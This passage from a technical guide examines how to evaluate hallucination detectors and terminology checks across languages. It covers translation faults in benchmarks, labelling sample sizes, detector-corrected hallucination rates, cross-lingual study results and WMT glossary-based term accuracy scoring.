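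Some translation errors change the question. In a Danish science item, "shorter distance" became "kortere tid" (shorter time), so a question about stopping distance became one about stopping time. In a French item, "Wrong", meant as a moral judgement, became "Faux", which means factually false. The Slovenian version of a mathematics problem replaced feet with metres, which invalidated the calculation. In each case, a model answered the English version correctly and the translated version incorrectly.

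This kind of fault corrupts the labels in a hallucination test. Suppose a model answers the Danish question correctly as written, but its answer doesn't match the English key. The test then counts a hallucination that never happened. If the detector accepts the answer, the test also wrongly records a missed error. These mistakes make both the model and the detector look less accurate in Danish than they are.

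Thellmann and colleagues compared eight models' answers on translated items with and without errors, controlling for the language, the benchmark, the model and whether it had solved the English original. Models were 6 to 8 points less likely to answer correctly when the translation contained an error. Using GPT-5.2's labels, they estimated a loss of about 4.3 points across all items. This is a correlation and may not be causal, since harder items may also be harder to translate.

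The ranking of the eight models barely changed when the researchers removed the estimated effect of translation errors. These errors matter more for comparing languages than for choosing a model, because all the models answer the same faulty items in a given language, but the share of faulty items can differ between languages. The researchers estimate that accuracy falls by 0.6 to 0.8 points for each additional 10% of items with an error. If 60% of the items were faulty in one language and 30% in another, models would score about 2 points lower in the first for that reason alone. This is far too little to explain the drop that Datta and colleagues found between English and Hindi, but it could easily explain a small gap between two European languages. The effect may be larger in languages that translation systems translate less accurately than DeepL translates these 20.

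Translating the parts of an item separately causes another kind of fault. *Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026) found this in several widely used benchmarks, including Global-MMLU, a version of MMLU in 42 languages. People had corrected only about a fifth of its machine-translated text. When a question and its answer options are translated separately, their grammar may no longer match. The grammar can also give the answer away. For example, a puzzle might say that a trophy won't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and ask which object is too big. In Ukrainian, "trophy" is masculine and "suitcase" is feminine, so the ending on "too big" shows which noun is meant. A model can then answer correctly from grammar alone, which inflates its score on what is meant to be a reasoning test.

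Yukhymenko and colleagues retranslated four benchmarks using language models that were given each question together with its answer options. The scores of several mid-sized models rose by an average of 3.4 points on Winogrande, a set of puzzles like the one about the suitcase, and 0.9 points on MMLU. The researchers take the rise as evidence of better translation. This is weak evidence by itself, since leaked answers also raise scores, but a separate judge model also preferred their MMLU translations in the three languages compared. In Bulgarian, models still did better on a Winogrande translation made with professional translators.

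Even a carefully translated test differs from one written in the language. Researchers at Alibaba found that natively localised benchmarks tracked human evaluations more closely than translated ones, and that human translations did better than automatic ones, according to Slator's *What AI Translation Can Do to Improve Multilingual LLM Evaluation*. One likely reason is that translation keeps the original test's subject matter. A test written for Americans will contain questions about counties in Texas and few about social grants in South Africa, so it can miss errors that South African users would meet.

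A translated test set is still useful for comparing languages, provided that a native speaker of each language checks every item against the original. If the Latvian reviewer, for example, rejects an item, the team should drop it in every language so that the comparison uses the same questions throughout.

### How many answers to label

The number of answers a team must label depends on what it wants to know. Recall is usually the most demanding figure, because only answers that really contain a hallucination count towards it. If the true recall is p and the team wants to estimate it to within d, 95% of the time, the standard formula for the number of hallucinated answers is

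n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

For a recall near 0.8 and a margin of 5 points (d = 0.05), this gives 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246. The team doesn't know in advance which answers are wrong, so it has to label enough of them to find 246:

| Share of answers with a hallucination | Answers to label |
| --- | --- |
| 2% | 12,300 |
| 10% | 2,460 |
| 20% | 1,230 |
| 70% | about 350 |

Testing the monitor costs more in languages where the model performs better, because annotators must read more answers to find the same number of errors. Annotation for mFAVA cost $4,581 for about 2,500 passage readings, or roughly $1.80 each. At that price, reading each answer once would cost about $2,250 if 20% of answers are wrong and over $22,000 if 2% are. A second reader would double the cost. Labelling only the answers that the detector flags would be much cheaper, but it measures precision and not recall,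 because the errors the detector missed are all among the unflagged answers.

When most answers are wrong, a sample contains few correct ones, which makes the false-alarm rate harder to estimate. A sample of 350 with 70% wrong has only about 105 correct answers, so a false-alarm rate near 5% would be uncertain by about 4 points either way. In the sample of 1,230 with 20% wrong, the margin is about 1.4 points.

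The formula assumes that errors are independent, so the team should count answers, not error spans. The 1,777 German spans in mFAVA come from only 300 passages, and a detector may miss several errors in one passage for the same reason.

Comparing recall between two languages takes more data than measuring it in one. With 246 hallucinated answers in each language, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points, so an observed gap of 5 points could easily be chance. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 492 in each. Measuring recall on one kind of error also takes more data. If wrong numbers occur in 2% of answers, finding 246 of them would mean labelling about 12,300 answers, so planted errors are the practical choice. The team can then check whether the detector does roughly as well on the few real wrong numbers it has.

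In a language with few annotators, a smaller sample can still show whether the shared monitor is failing badly. If 20% of answers are hallucinated, labelling about 250 answers yields about 50 hallucinations. With that many, a measured recall of 0.8 has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, which is too wide to rank languages but narrow enough to distinguish a detector that catches 80% of hallucinations from one that catches half.

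## Measuring how often models hallucinate in each language

A sample too small to measure a detector's recall can still be used to estimate roughly how often the model hallucinates. If people label 500 randomly chosen Turkish answers and find hallucinations in 50 of them, the estimated rate is 10%, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points. Few multilingual studies do this, because hand-labelling answers from many models in dozens of languages costs too much. Most run a detector over the answers and count what it flags. But detectors make mistakes, and may make more in some languages than in others.

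### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

Ul Islam and colleagues measure the share of tokens that are hallucinated. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a model writes one at a time. Suppose a model writes N tokens in some language and the detector flags H of them. If its precision in that language is P, then P × H of the flagged tokens really are hallucinated. The detector also misses some. If its recall is R, the ones it caught are a share R of all the hallucinated tokens, so the total is P × H / R. Dividing by N gives the corrected rate:

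rate = (P × H) / (R × N)

A detector can flag the same number of tokens in two languages even when the model hallucinates almost twice as much in one of them. For example, it might flag 900 of 10,000 tokens in each language, a raw rate of 9%. In the first language, its precision is 0.6, so 540 of the flags are right. Its recall is 0.5, so those 540 are half of the hallucinated tokens, which makes the total 1,080 and the corrected rate 10.8%. In the second language, its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 0.8, so 450 flags are right, the total is about 563, and the corrected rate is 5.6%.

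The correction depends only on the ratio of precision to recall, so it hardly changes if both are too high by a similar factor. This matters because ul Islam and colleagues had human labels in only five languages and used GPT-4's labels for the rest, and their detector scored much higher on GPT-4's labels. To test whether the choice of labels affected the results, they estimated the hallucination rates of three models in the five languages with each set of labels. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.83.

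Some of that correlation arises because both estimates start from the same flags. But going by the detector's precision and recall in each language, switching from GPT-4's labels to human ones lowers every German estimate by about 25% and raises every Turkish one by about 11%. GPT-4's labels are therefore good enough to tell a rate of 10% from a rate of 2%, but not to rank two languages whose rates are close.

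The formula also assumes that the detector's precision on the test set holds for real answers, but precision depends on how common errors are. In mFAVA, the test set with planted errors, annotators marked nearly four errors per passage of three to five sentences, and real answers probably contain fewer. For example, a detector with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% has a precision of 87% on a test set where 30% of tokens are hallucinated. In 10,000 tokens of real answers where 5% are hallucinated, it flags 400 of the 500 hallucinated tokens and 475 correct ones. With those 875 flags and a precision of 87%, the formula gives a hallucination rate of 9.5%, almost double the true 5%.

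A team can avoid this by using the false-alarm rate, which doesn't depend on how common errors are. If a is the false-alarm rate and F is the share of tokens flagged, then

rate = (F − a) / (R − a)

In the example, this gives (8.75 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 5%, which is the correct rate. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The formula still assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate are the same in practice as on the test set. If real errors are subtler than planted ones, recall will be lower in practice and both formulas will give too low a rate. The two biases in ul Islam and colleagues' estimates therefore have opposite effects, and the size of each may vary by language.

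### Thirty languages and no resource gap

Ul Islam and colleagues applied their formula to 11 open models from six families, with about 2 to 9 billion parameters. For each of 30 languages, they picked random articles from that language's Wikipedia, and GPT-4 wrote up to two questions about the opening summary of each, for a total of 51,133 questions. The models wrote long answers from memory, and the detector compared each answer with the summary. In a manual check of 50 questions in each of five languages, the article contained the answer to 98% of the questions.

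Each model hallucinated between 7% and 12% of its tokens on average. The rate was lowest in Sindhi (5.83%) and highest in Hebrew (16.81%), though one would expect the reverse because Sindhi is the lower-resource language. Across all 30 languages, the researchers found no correlation between resource level and hallucination rate.

Much of the difference between the Sindhi and Hebrew rates comes from the correction. On GPT-4's labels, the detector's precision was about 82% in both languages, but its recall was 69% in Sindhi and only 33% in Hebrew. The formula therefore multiplies the Sindhi flags by about 1.2 and the Hebrew flags by about 2.5. Dividing the corrected rates by these factors shows that the detector flagged roughly 4.9% of tokens in Sindhi and 6.7% in Hebrew. The large correction for Hebrew may well be right, since the detector missed two thirds of the errors, but the resulting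 rate depends heavily on one measurement of recall, made without any human labels. If the true recall were 50%, the Hebrew rate would be about 11%.

The choice of articles may also have favoured the smaller languages. The researchers wanted about 1,000 articles per language, each at least 2,000 characters long, edited by many people and free of warning tags such as "unreferenced". They found 999 in Hebrew, 519 in Sindhi and only 186 in Hindi. In a small Wikipedia, the articles that pass this filter are probably about well-known places and people, which models know more about, while a random Hebrew article is more likely to cover something obscure. The Sindhi questions could then be easier, and a model could have a lower hallucination rate in Sindhi than in Hebrew even if its Sindhi is worse.

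The range of languages also excluded those that GPT-4 wrote worst, where a gap between high- and low-resource languages would probably be widest.

The clearest pattern was that models officially supporting more languages hallucinated more, with a correlation of 0.88. The two Gemma models had the lowest rates. They claim to support only English, whereas the EuroLLM models support 35 languages. One possible explanation is that a small model has less capacity for each language when it supports more of them. Consistent with this, the gap in hallucination rates between small models (up to 3 billion parameters) and larger ones (7 to 9 billion) widened as the number of supported languages rose. But the comparison covers only six model families, which also differ in training data and tuning, so the number of languages may not be the cause.

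A low hallucination rate also doesn't show how informative a model's answers are. A model that gives vague answers makes few checkable claims and so few errors. Ul Islam and colleagues chose not to measure how many relevant facts an answer contains, because this is hard even in English.

### The same questions in five languages

The other way to compare languages is to ask the same questions in each. Datta and colleagues built mTREx from a large collection of facts taken from Wikipedia. Its questions cover the capitals and official languages of places and the countries things are in, with about 2,500 questions of each kind per language. They dropped other kinds of question that would have produced misleading errors, such as those about heads of government. Many of the recorded answers to these were out of date, so a model with newer knowledge would have seemed to hallucinate. They also used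 multiple-choice questions with four options on science and the humanities from Global-MMLU.

They tested four open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Average accuracy (in %) was:

| | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capitals | 77 | 64 | 32 | 28 | 26 |
| Countries | 78 | 51 | 34 | 28 | 27 |
| Official languages | 81 | 74 | 41 | 31 | 38 |
| Science (multiple choice) | 61 | 54 | 42 | 42 | not tested |
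| Humanities (multiple choice) | 66 | 56 | 46 | 42 | not tested |

On questions about capitals, accuracy was 64% lower in Bengali than in English and 66% lower in Urdu, in relative terms. This is the largest resource gap in any of these studies, but exact string matching was also least reliable on these questions. It rejected variant spellings in the other languages and sometimes accepted wrong answers in English. Asked for the capital of Houghton County in Michigan, a model answered that "Houghton County is a county" whose seat is Hancock. The program marked this correct because the county's name contains the reference answer, "Houghton".

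The hand check of Llama-3.3-70B's answers puts a rough limit on this effect. People disagreed with string matching on 10% of the answers in English and 20% in Hindi. If string matching had accepted a wrong answer in every English disagreement and rejected a correct one in every Hindi disagreement, Llama's accuracy would be 76% in English and 64% in Hindi, instead of 86% and 44%. The gap would shrink from 42 points to 12.

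The questions about countries are better evidence, because string matching agreed with people on 94 to 96% of answers in English, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Llama-3.3-70B scored 84% in English but only 56% in Hindi, 45% in Bengali and 43% in Urdu. Bad translations explain some of this gap, since native speakers rejected between 8% and 14% of a sample of these questions. But even if Llama missed every badly translated question, and string matching rejected a correct answer each time it disagreed with people, about half the gap would remain in Hindi and Urdu and more than two thirds in Bengali. The evidence is less clear for German, where Llama scored 57%, because translation and string-matching errors together could explain most of the drop from English.

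The multiple-choice questions avoid string matching because each answer is a single letter. The drops in accuracy look much smaller on these questions, but a model that guesses gets a quarter of them right. On science, the models scored 36 points above guessing in English and 17 points above it in Hindi and Bengali, so their margin over guessing fell by about half. There is therefore a gap even when spelling can't affect the score, though these questions also have translation errors.

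### Biographies in 19 languages

Tests with short answers don't show whether models also hallucinate more when they write at length. *Multilingual hallucination gaps* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024) tested this by asking six open models, which are now old, for biographies of 485 well-known people who had Wikipedia pages in all 19 languages studied. It scored each biography with FActScore, in which a language model splits the text into short statements that each contain one fact. For each statement, the software retrieves the relevant passage from Wikipedia, and the language model decides whether the passage supports it. The score is the share of facts supported, with a penalty for biographies with fewer than ten facts.

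They ran the test in three ways, varying the language of the prompt and of the reference. These are the average scores in %:

| Resource level | Prompt in English, English Wikipedia | Prompt in the language, English Wikipedia | Prompt and Wikipedia in the language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 73.7 | 71.8 | 70.3 |
| High (such as French, Chinese) | 70.2 | 69.3 | 58.5 |
| Medium (such as Turkish, Hindi) | 64.7 | 61.3 | 47.8 |
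| Low (such as Tamil, Swahili) | 56.9 | 47.6 | 44.4 |

The three tests are almost the same for English, so the 3.4-point spread in the top row shows roughly how noisy the scores are. The drop from English to the low-resource languages is far larger than that in every column. Scores also vary a good deal within each group, and few biographies in Javanese and Malay counted because the models rarely replied in those languages.

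The last two columns come from the same kind of prompt, but medium-resource languages trail English by about 10 points when the reference is English Wikipedia and by more than 22 when it is each language's own Wikipedia. The biographies were no worse in the second test, but the smaller Wikipedias contain less, and the model that checked the facts, Mistral 7B, had to process languages other than English. It often translated the facts into English without being told to. A team that checks each language against its own Wikipedia could therefore mistake gaps in that Wikipedia or errors by the checker for hallucinations.

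The first two columns use the same reference but different prompts. For low-resource languages such as Swahili, asking in English for a biography in that language gave a score 9 points higher than asking in the language itself. The models evidently had information that they failed to use when asked in the low-resource language, as with the question about Irion County.

*Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages* (Das, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern, with more hallucination in Hindi and Farsi than in Mandarin. Its evidence is much weaker because it relies on automatic scores such as word overlap, which don't measure whether an answer is true.

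### Reading from a given text

All these models answered from memory. Many services instead give the model a document and ask it to answer from that, which should help in languages where the model knows little. Thoresen and Smart tested this with their benchmark, MultiWikiQHalluA. The model gets a Wikipedia article and a question whose answer appears word for word in the article. A small classifier, trained separately for each language on correct answers and on answers with planted errors, then marks the hallucinated tokens. They ran 1,000 questions in each of four languages and found these shares of answers (in %) with at least one flagged token:

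| | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7 | 17 | 52 | 60 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 | 4 | 12 | 26 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 | 6 | 13 | 27 |
| Cogito-Qwen-32B | 1 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| Cogito-Llama-70B | 3 | 6 | 8 | 19 |

The languages rank in the same order for all five models, and that order matches the languages' resource levels. Even when it was given the answer, the model that did best on Icelandic had a flag in nearly one in five of its Icelandic responses.

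These rates are based on raw flags, uncorrected for the classifiers' precision and recall, and Thoresen and Smart warn that false alarms may inflate them in lower-resource languages. This is less of a worry for Danish, where every model had a higher rate than in German even though the two classifiers were equally accurate on planted errors, at about 90% of tokens. The paper gives no accuracy figures for Icelandic, so the high rates there could come from a classifier that often mistakes unfamiliar words for errors. But the Icelandic classifier flagged 36% of tokens from the smallest model and only 15% from Cogito-Llama-70B. If false alarms are about equally common for both models, they can't exceed 15% of tokens, so most of the smallest model's flags are genuine. The differences between models in Icelandic are therefore more trustworthy than the difference between Icelandic and English.

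### Why the results disagree

| | Long answers | mTREx | Biographies | MultiWikiQHalluA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Languages | 30 | 5 | 19 | 4 |
| Source of answers | Memory | Memory | Memory | Given text |
| Unit | Token | Answer | Fact | Token and answer |
| Same questions in each language | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Corrected for detector errors | Yes | No detector | No | No |
| Higher rate in lower-resource languages | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

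Some of the disagreement comes from the unit used to count hallucinations. Suppose each statement a model makes has a 5% chance of being false, whatever the language. An answer with four statements has a 19% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with twelve has a 46% chance. Ul Islam and colleagues found that models write longer answers in high-resource languages, and that these answers contain more hallucinated tokens, although the rate per token stays about the same. Their models might therefore have higher hallucination rates in high-resource languages if the rate were measured per answer.

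The biographies show that a language can have a higher error rate but fewer errors per text. When Chataigner and colleagues prompted the models in the target language and checked the results against English Wikipedia, English biographies contained 82 facts on average and those in low-resource languages contained 34. Multiplying by the share of unsupported facts gives about 23 errors per English biography and 18 per low-resource one. The low-resource biographies have fewer errors because they contain fewer facts, even though a larger share of those facts is unsupported.

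A monitor that blocks or flags whole answers needs the rate per answer, because its precision depends on that base rate. The rate per fact is fairer for comparing a model's reliability in two languages. Tokens are the least convenient unit. Thoresen and Smart point out that models split words from smaller languages into more tokens. The rate per token would stay the same if this affected all words equally, but rare names probably split into more tokens than common words, and models often get names wrong.

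The unit can't explain everything, though, because MultiWikiQHalluA also finds a gap per token. Cogito-Llama-70B's rate was 2% in English and 15% in Icelandic. Like ul Islam and colleagues, MultiWikiQHalluA takes its articles from each language's own Wikipedia. An easier choice of articles can hide the gap when the model answers from memory, but not when it has the article in front of it, because then it matters much less whether the subject is famous. Easier articles are probably the main reason ul Islam and colleagues found no correlation, along with noise from the correction and the missing languages at the low end.

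On balance, the evidence suggests that models answer the same question wrongly more often in a low-resource language. Both studies that hold the questions constant find this gap, and the results on countries and multiple choice show that string matching doesn't fully explain it. The study by ul Islam and colleagues suggests that the questions can matter as much as the language, so a team has to measure the base rate for its monitor on its own users' questions.

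### How far this applies to current leading models

None of the four studies in the table above tested a leading commercial model, and the largest model in any of them had 72 billion parameters. On the mTREx questions about countries, the gap between English and Hindi was 40 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 28 for the 70-billion one, but the gap between English and Urdu fell only from 45 to 41. In MultiWikiQHalluA, the gap between English and Icelandic was 53 points for the smallest model and 16 or 17 for the two largest. Because the gaps were smaller in larger models but didn't close, the order of the languages is more likely to carry over to a leading model than the hallucination rates are. The finding that models with more languages hallucinate more is the least likely to carry over, because it was strongest in the smallest models.

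There is less direct evidence on leading models. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) asked several models from spring 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which languages they support, wording the question in several ways. Across all the wordings, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each named 187 languages and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite named 18, but many languages appeared in only some replies. A model's own list is therefore an unreliable basis for an operator to decide which languages to offer.

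The study also had the models write longer texts in 141 languages. All of them kept to the requested language when it was high-resource, and they differed most in low-resource languages. When they failed at other tasks, they usually gave incorrect output rather than refusing. These tests measure language ability more than factual accuracy, but the results suggest that users of low-resource languages often get no warning when a model can't do a task well in their language.

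Developers publish some figures themselves. Anthropic's documentation page *Multilingual support* gives test scores for several older Claude models in each language as a percentage of their English scores. Such figures can make differences in error rates look small. If a model gets 90% of questions right in English and scores 95% of that in another language, its accuracy there is 85.5%. Its error rate is then 14.5%, compared with 10% in English, which is 45% higher.

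A more relevant test is ECLeKTic, a Google dataset with questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 12.1% of the questions wrongly across 12 languages and said it was unsure on 55.2%. If the rest were correct, it got about a third right, and 27% of the answers it attempted were wrong. The questions are deliberately hard, so error rates in everyday use should be lower. The figures pool all 12 languages, so they don't show which ones were worse.

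A model that often declines to answer needs to be measured differently from the small models in the earlier studies. Suppose it is asked 100 questions in each of two languages. In the first, it answers 60 correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30. In the second, it answers 20 correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 70. It gives wrong answers to 10% of the questions in both languages, but 14% of its attempted answers are wrong in the first language and 33% in the second. The error rate among attempted answers is the base rate for a monitor that checks only those answers. Reporting only the share of all questions answered wrongly would hide the higher error rate in the second language and the fact that most questions there get no answer.

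How often a model declines to answer can also change with an update. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that output quality varies by language. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gives more correct answers and more wrong ones. Its overall score, which weighs wrong answers against correct ones, is about the same. An operator who checked only that score would see no reason to measure again, even though there would now be more hallucinations for the monitor to catch.

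For a model in use, published rates mainly help a team decide which languages to check first. The team can measure its own rates by labelling about 500 answers per language as correct, wrong or declined, and repeating this whenever the model changes. Samples of that size would clearly show a difference like the one between Danish (8%) and Icelandic (19%) for Cogito-Llama-70B, but a difference like the one between German (6%) and Danish (8%) could easily be due to chance.

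## Checking that specialised terms are right

A reader who doesn't know the field can mark an answer as correct even when it uses the wrong technical term, because the rest of the sentence reads well. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (Liao and Melero, 2026) gives the example of "pull request", a programmer's proposal to merge changes into shared code. A translation system may translate this into Spanish as "solicitud de extracción" (extraction request). The phrase is grammatical and understandable, but Spanish-speaking developers and the software they work with use the English term.

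Models tend to choose the wording that was most common in their training text, but the right term depends on the field, the product and sometimes the client. *Mitigating Language Barriers in Education* (2025) found that most errors in school materials translated from Czech into Ukrainian were in vocabulary, particularly subject terms, and that biology was the worst subject. In commercial translation, a single wrong term can breach a contract (Di Rosa, 2026, *Multi-Agent Orchestration for Terminology-Constrained Machine Translation in Industrial Localization*). The usual safeguard is a glossary of required translations and a program that checks whether the model used them.

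### Scoring terms against a glossary

WMT ran terminology tasks in 2021, 2023, 2025 and 2026. The term accuracy score from 2025 suits monitoring because it needs only the source text, the translation and a glossary. *Findings of the WMT25 Terminology Translation Task* (Semenov, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the score in full.

One test sentence, from the help pages of the German software company SAP, contains the instruction to "Open the consumption model containing the measures and attributes" that the user wants. Its glossary has one entry, which translates "consumption model" as "Verbrauchsmodell". The program checks that "consumption model" is in the English sentence, then looks for "Verbrauchsmodell" in the German translation. The term scores 1 if "Verbrauchsmodell" is there and 0 if it isn't, even if the model wrote "Konsummodell", which also means consumption model. Term accuracy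 is the number of terms that score 1 divided by the number of glossary terms found in the source sentences, over the whole test set.

In a long document the same term can occur many times, so the program counts instead of giving a yes or no. For each term it calculates

ratio = min(uses of the required translation / uses of the source term, 1)

and then averages the ratios over all terms. If a manual mentions the consumption model ten times and the translation contains "Verbrauchsmodell" seven times, the ratio is 0.7. If the translation contains it twelve times, the cap keeps the ratio at 1, so a surplus of one term can't make up for a shortage of another. Every term has the same weight, whether it occurs once or fifty times.

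The program counts a term wherever it appears, so a translation with "Verbrauchsmodell" in the wrong clause still gets a full score. It can also miss mistakes when a glossary allows several translations of a term, because it adds up the uses of all of them. For example, "Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA)" counts as two uses for one mention in the source, and the extra use can hide a mistake later in the document.

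Term consistency is scored separately and doesn't need a glossary. A language model finds the translation of each source term in each segment. The program treats the most frequent translation of a term as the standard, calculates the share of uses that match it, and averages these shares across all terms. If the manual has the correct term, "Verbrauchsmodell", seven times and "Konsummodell" three times, the term's consistency is 0.7. If the counts are reversed, consistency is still 0.7, but accuracy falls to 0.3. A model can therefore score 1 for consistency by always using the same wrong term.

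### Word endings

A plain text search works for "Verbrauchsmodell" because its German endings come after the glossary form, so the plural "Verbrauchsmodelle" still contains the whole word. Many languages change the word itself. In a sample that WMT published for the 2026 task, the English text mentions a camshaft three times, and the Polish glossary entry is "wał rozrządu". The sample translation correctly uses "wału rozrządu" twice and "wale rozrządu" once, because Polish grammar requires those cases. Neither form contains the string "wał rozrządu", so a plain search scores the translation 0 out of 3.

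The solution is a lemmatiser, software that reduces each word to its dictionary form. The 2025 program searched each translation twice, once for the exact glossary entry and once after lemmatising both the translation and the entry, and kept the higher result. The entry needs lemmatising too because it contains "rozrządu", an inflected form of "rozrząd". After lemmatising, "wału" and "wale" both become "wał", and the translation scores 3 out of 3.

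The source text needs similar care. The sample glossary also has an entry for "cam". A plain search finds it four times in the English passage, once by itself and three times inside "camshaft". The Polish passage correctly mentions a cam once, so the ratio would be 0.25. Searching for whole words avoids this.

Lemmatised matching misses wrong endings. A translation that left "wał rozrządu" in its dictionary form in all three places would be ungrammatical but still score 3 out of 3. In 2026, WMT therefore added a separate check of whether each term fits the grammar of its sentence.

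A monitor that doesn't lemmatise can make a heavily inflected language look worse than it is. Liao and Melero had their model translate sentences from European medicines documents without a glossary, then checked for the expected terms with a matcher that ignored differences in capitals, punctuation and spacing. It found at least one term missing in 49% of sentences translated from Spanish into Swedish, 63% into Finnish and 64% into Hungarian. Some of that gap may be real, but the matcher could also have counted a correct Finnish term as missing because it was in a different grammatical case from the expected one.

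For languages with no good lemmatiser, a stemmer, which cuts off endings by rule, is a cruder substitute. *Dynamic Terminology Integration for COVID-19 and other Emerging Domains* (Bergmanis and Pinnis, 2021) used stemmers to find terms in source texts, partly because stemmers cover more low-resource languages. But a stemmer that only removes endings would reduce "wału" to "wał" and "wale" to "wal", so the two forms would still not match.

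### Results from the 2025 campaign

The 2025 campaign had two tracks. In the sentence track, 13 teams entered 20 systems that translated SAP help text from English into Spanish, German and Russian, with 500 sentences per language. The document track used chapters of up to 2,000 English words from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's annual reports. Four systems translated these between English and Traditional Chinese in both directions, using glossaries of up to about 1,000 entries.

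Each system translated the texts under three conditions: with no glossary, with the proper glossary, and with a list of random ordinary words from the text and their correct translations. Any list taken from the reference translation reveals part of the answer, so the random-word condition measures how much of the improvement comes from that alone.

These are the sentence track's term accuracy scores (in %) with the proper glossary, for two of the best systems, the organisers' baseline and two weaker systems:

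| | Spanish | German | Russian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| laniqo | 98.7 | 99.4 | 99.6 |
| o3-term-guide | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano (baseline) | 95.2 | 89.0 | 88.0 |
| CommandA-WMT | 81.9 | 86.9 | 70.7 |
| CurTermNLLB | 76.5 | 79.0 | 34.6 |

The best systems are almost perfect in all three languages. With about 530 terms per language, one percentage point is about five terms, so the differences between these systems mean little. Di Rosa later reported an average of 99.4% on the same test. The last three systems in the table all did worst in Russian. The matching program can't be the main cause of their lower Russian scores, since it recognised over 99% of the Russian terms from the best systems.

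When o3-term-guide had random words instead of the glossary, its accuracy on the same terms fell to 49%. This suggests that a model without the client's glossary will often fail a check against that glossary. The model's error rate on technical terms in general may be different, because the organisers chose terms that SAP's human editors had corrected in machine translations, so the test contains an unusual number of difficult ones. Some of the misses were also probably acceptable synonyms.

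Scores in the document track were much lower:

| | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MeGuMa | 96.6 | 62.4 |
| Erlendur | 85.4 | 71.9 |
| CommandA-WMT | 78.9 | 88.3 |
| STITCH | 70.9 | 74.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano (baseline) | 51.6 | 57.9 |

MeGuMa was the best system in one direction and the second worst in the other, so a team should measure term accuracy separately for each direction. The glossary made little difference to Erlendur's translations into English, which scored 71.9% with it and 69.6% with random words. Their consistency was 92%, so Erlendur was mostly repeating its own term choices.

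The subject, the languages and the scoring formula also changed between the two tracks, so the gap isn't purely an effect of length. Some of the misses may also be good writing. If the Chinese text repeats an institution's full name and the English translation uses "it" instead, the ratio drops even though nothing is wrong.

Semenov and colleagues also gave two LLM judges, GPT-4o and GPT-5, the glossary and had them mark errors in the documents. GPT-4o sometimes reported a terminology error where the translation matched the glossary exactly, so the organisers gave more weight to GPT-5. A monitor can avoid these false alarms by running the string check first and sending only the mismatches to the judge.

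### From COVID-19 to Basque

The first campaign, in 2021, covered medical texts, including material on COVID-19, from English into French, Chinese, Russian and Korean and from Czech into German. Bergmanis and Pinnis found serious errors in its glossaries. The Russian for "swine flu epidemic" was listed as a correct translation of "flu epidemic", and the German name of the summer games as a correct translation of the Czech for the Winter Paralympics. A monitor using these glossaries would miss both mistakes. The pandemic terms were also largely familiar. Over 99% of the term uses in the Russian and German development data already occurred in the training data, and a system without a glossary translated 76% of terms correctly into Russian, 82% into German and 89% into French.

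In 2023 the task covered translation between English and Chinese, Czech and German, using texts that included research abstracts and web novels. Random words improved overall translation quality about as much as real terms did, which cast doubt on the value of glossaries. By 2025 the best systems gained more from the proper glossary than from random words.

The 2026 campaign dropped the sentence track and added two target languages with rich morphology, Polish (translated from English) and Basque (translated from Spanish). In one track, systems got a single glossary for a whole collection of documents, including many terms irrelevant to the document being translated. Liao and Melero report official scores for the eight of the track's 22 submissions with the highest average term accuracy. Their accuracy ranged from 91.6% to 97.2% in Polish and from 91.7% to 96.4% in Basque. Current systems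 can therefore follow a glossary through whole documents, even in a fairly small language.

The organisers' findings paper, listed on the programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, is subtitled "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them". Liao and Melero describe one form of this difficulty in their own system, which searched each piece of a document for glossary terms and gave the model only the entries it found. If the system failed to recognise an inflected term, the model did not receive its entry.

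A monitor can't check the translation of a term it doesn't detect in the source text. Terms are easy to miss because writers shorten them, reorder their words and turn them into acronyms. *TermJudge* (Dahan, Yvon and Bawden, 2026) found that lemma matching alone would miss about 15% of the term uses that the authors' own search tool detected in scientific texts. A high accuracy score may therefore cover only the terms that were easy to find.

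### When a mismatch isn't an error

The human reference translations in the 2026 campaign scored 99.1% in Basque but 93.6% in Polish, where five of the eight best systems scored higher. One likely reason, according to Liao and Melero, is that the Polish glossary gives "klapa bagażnika" for both "boot lid" and "trunk lid", so a translation of "both the boot lid and the trunk lid" that follows the glossary has to name the same part twice. Any editor would change that, and an automatic quality metric rated the version that broke the glossary higher. Liao and Melero leave open how such sentences should be scored.

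These figures give a rough idea of how many false alarms to expect. Suppose each document has 40 terms, and a monitor sends it to a reviewer if any term fails to match. If mismatches are independent and as common as in the human translations, the monitor would flag about 93% of professionally translated Polish documents and 30% of Basque ones. Some of those mismatches may be real errors, and only the Polish texts include medicine, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, a tolerance that works for Basque would probably send Polish reviewers too many documents.

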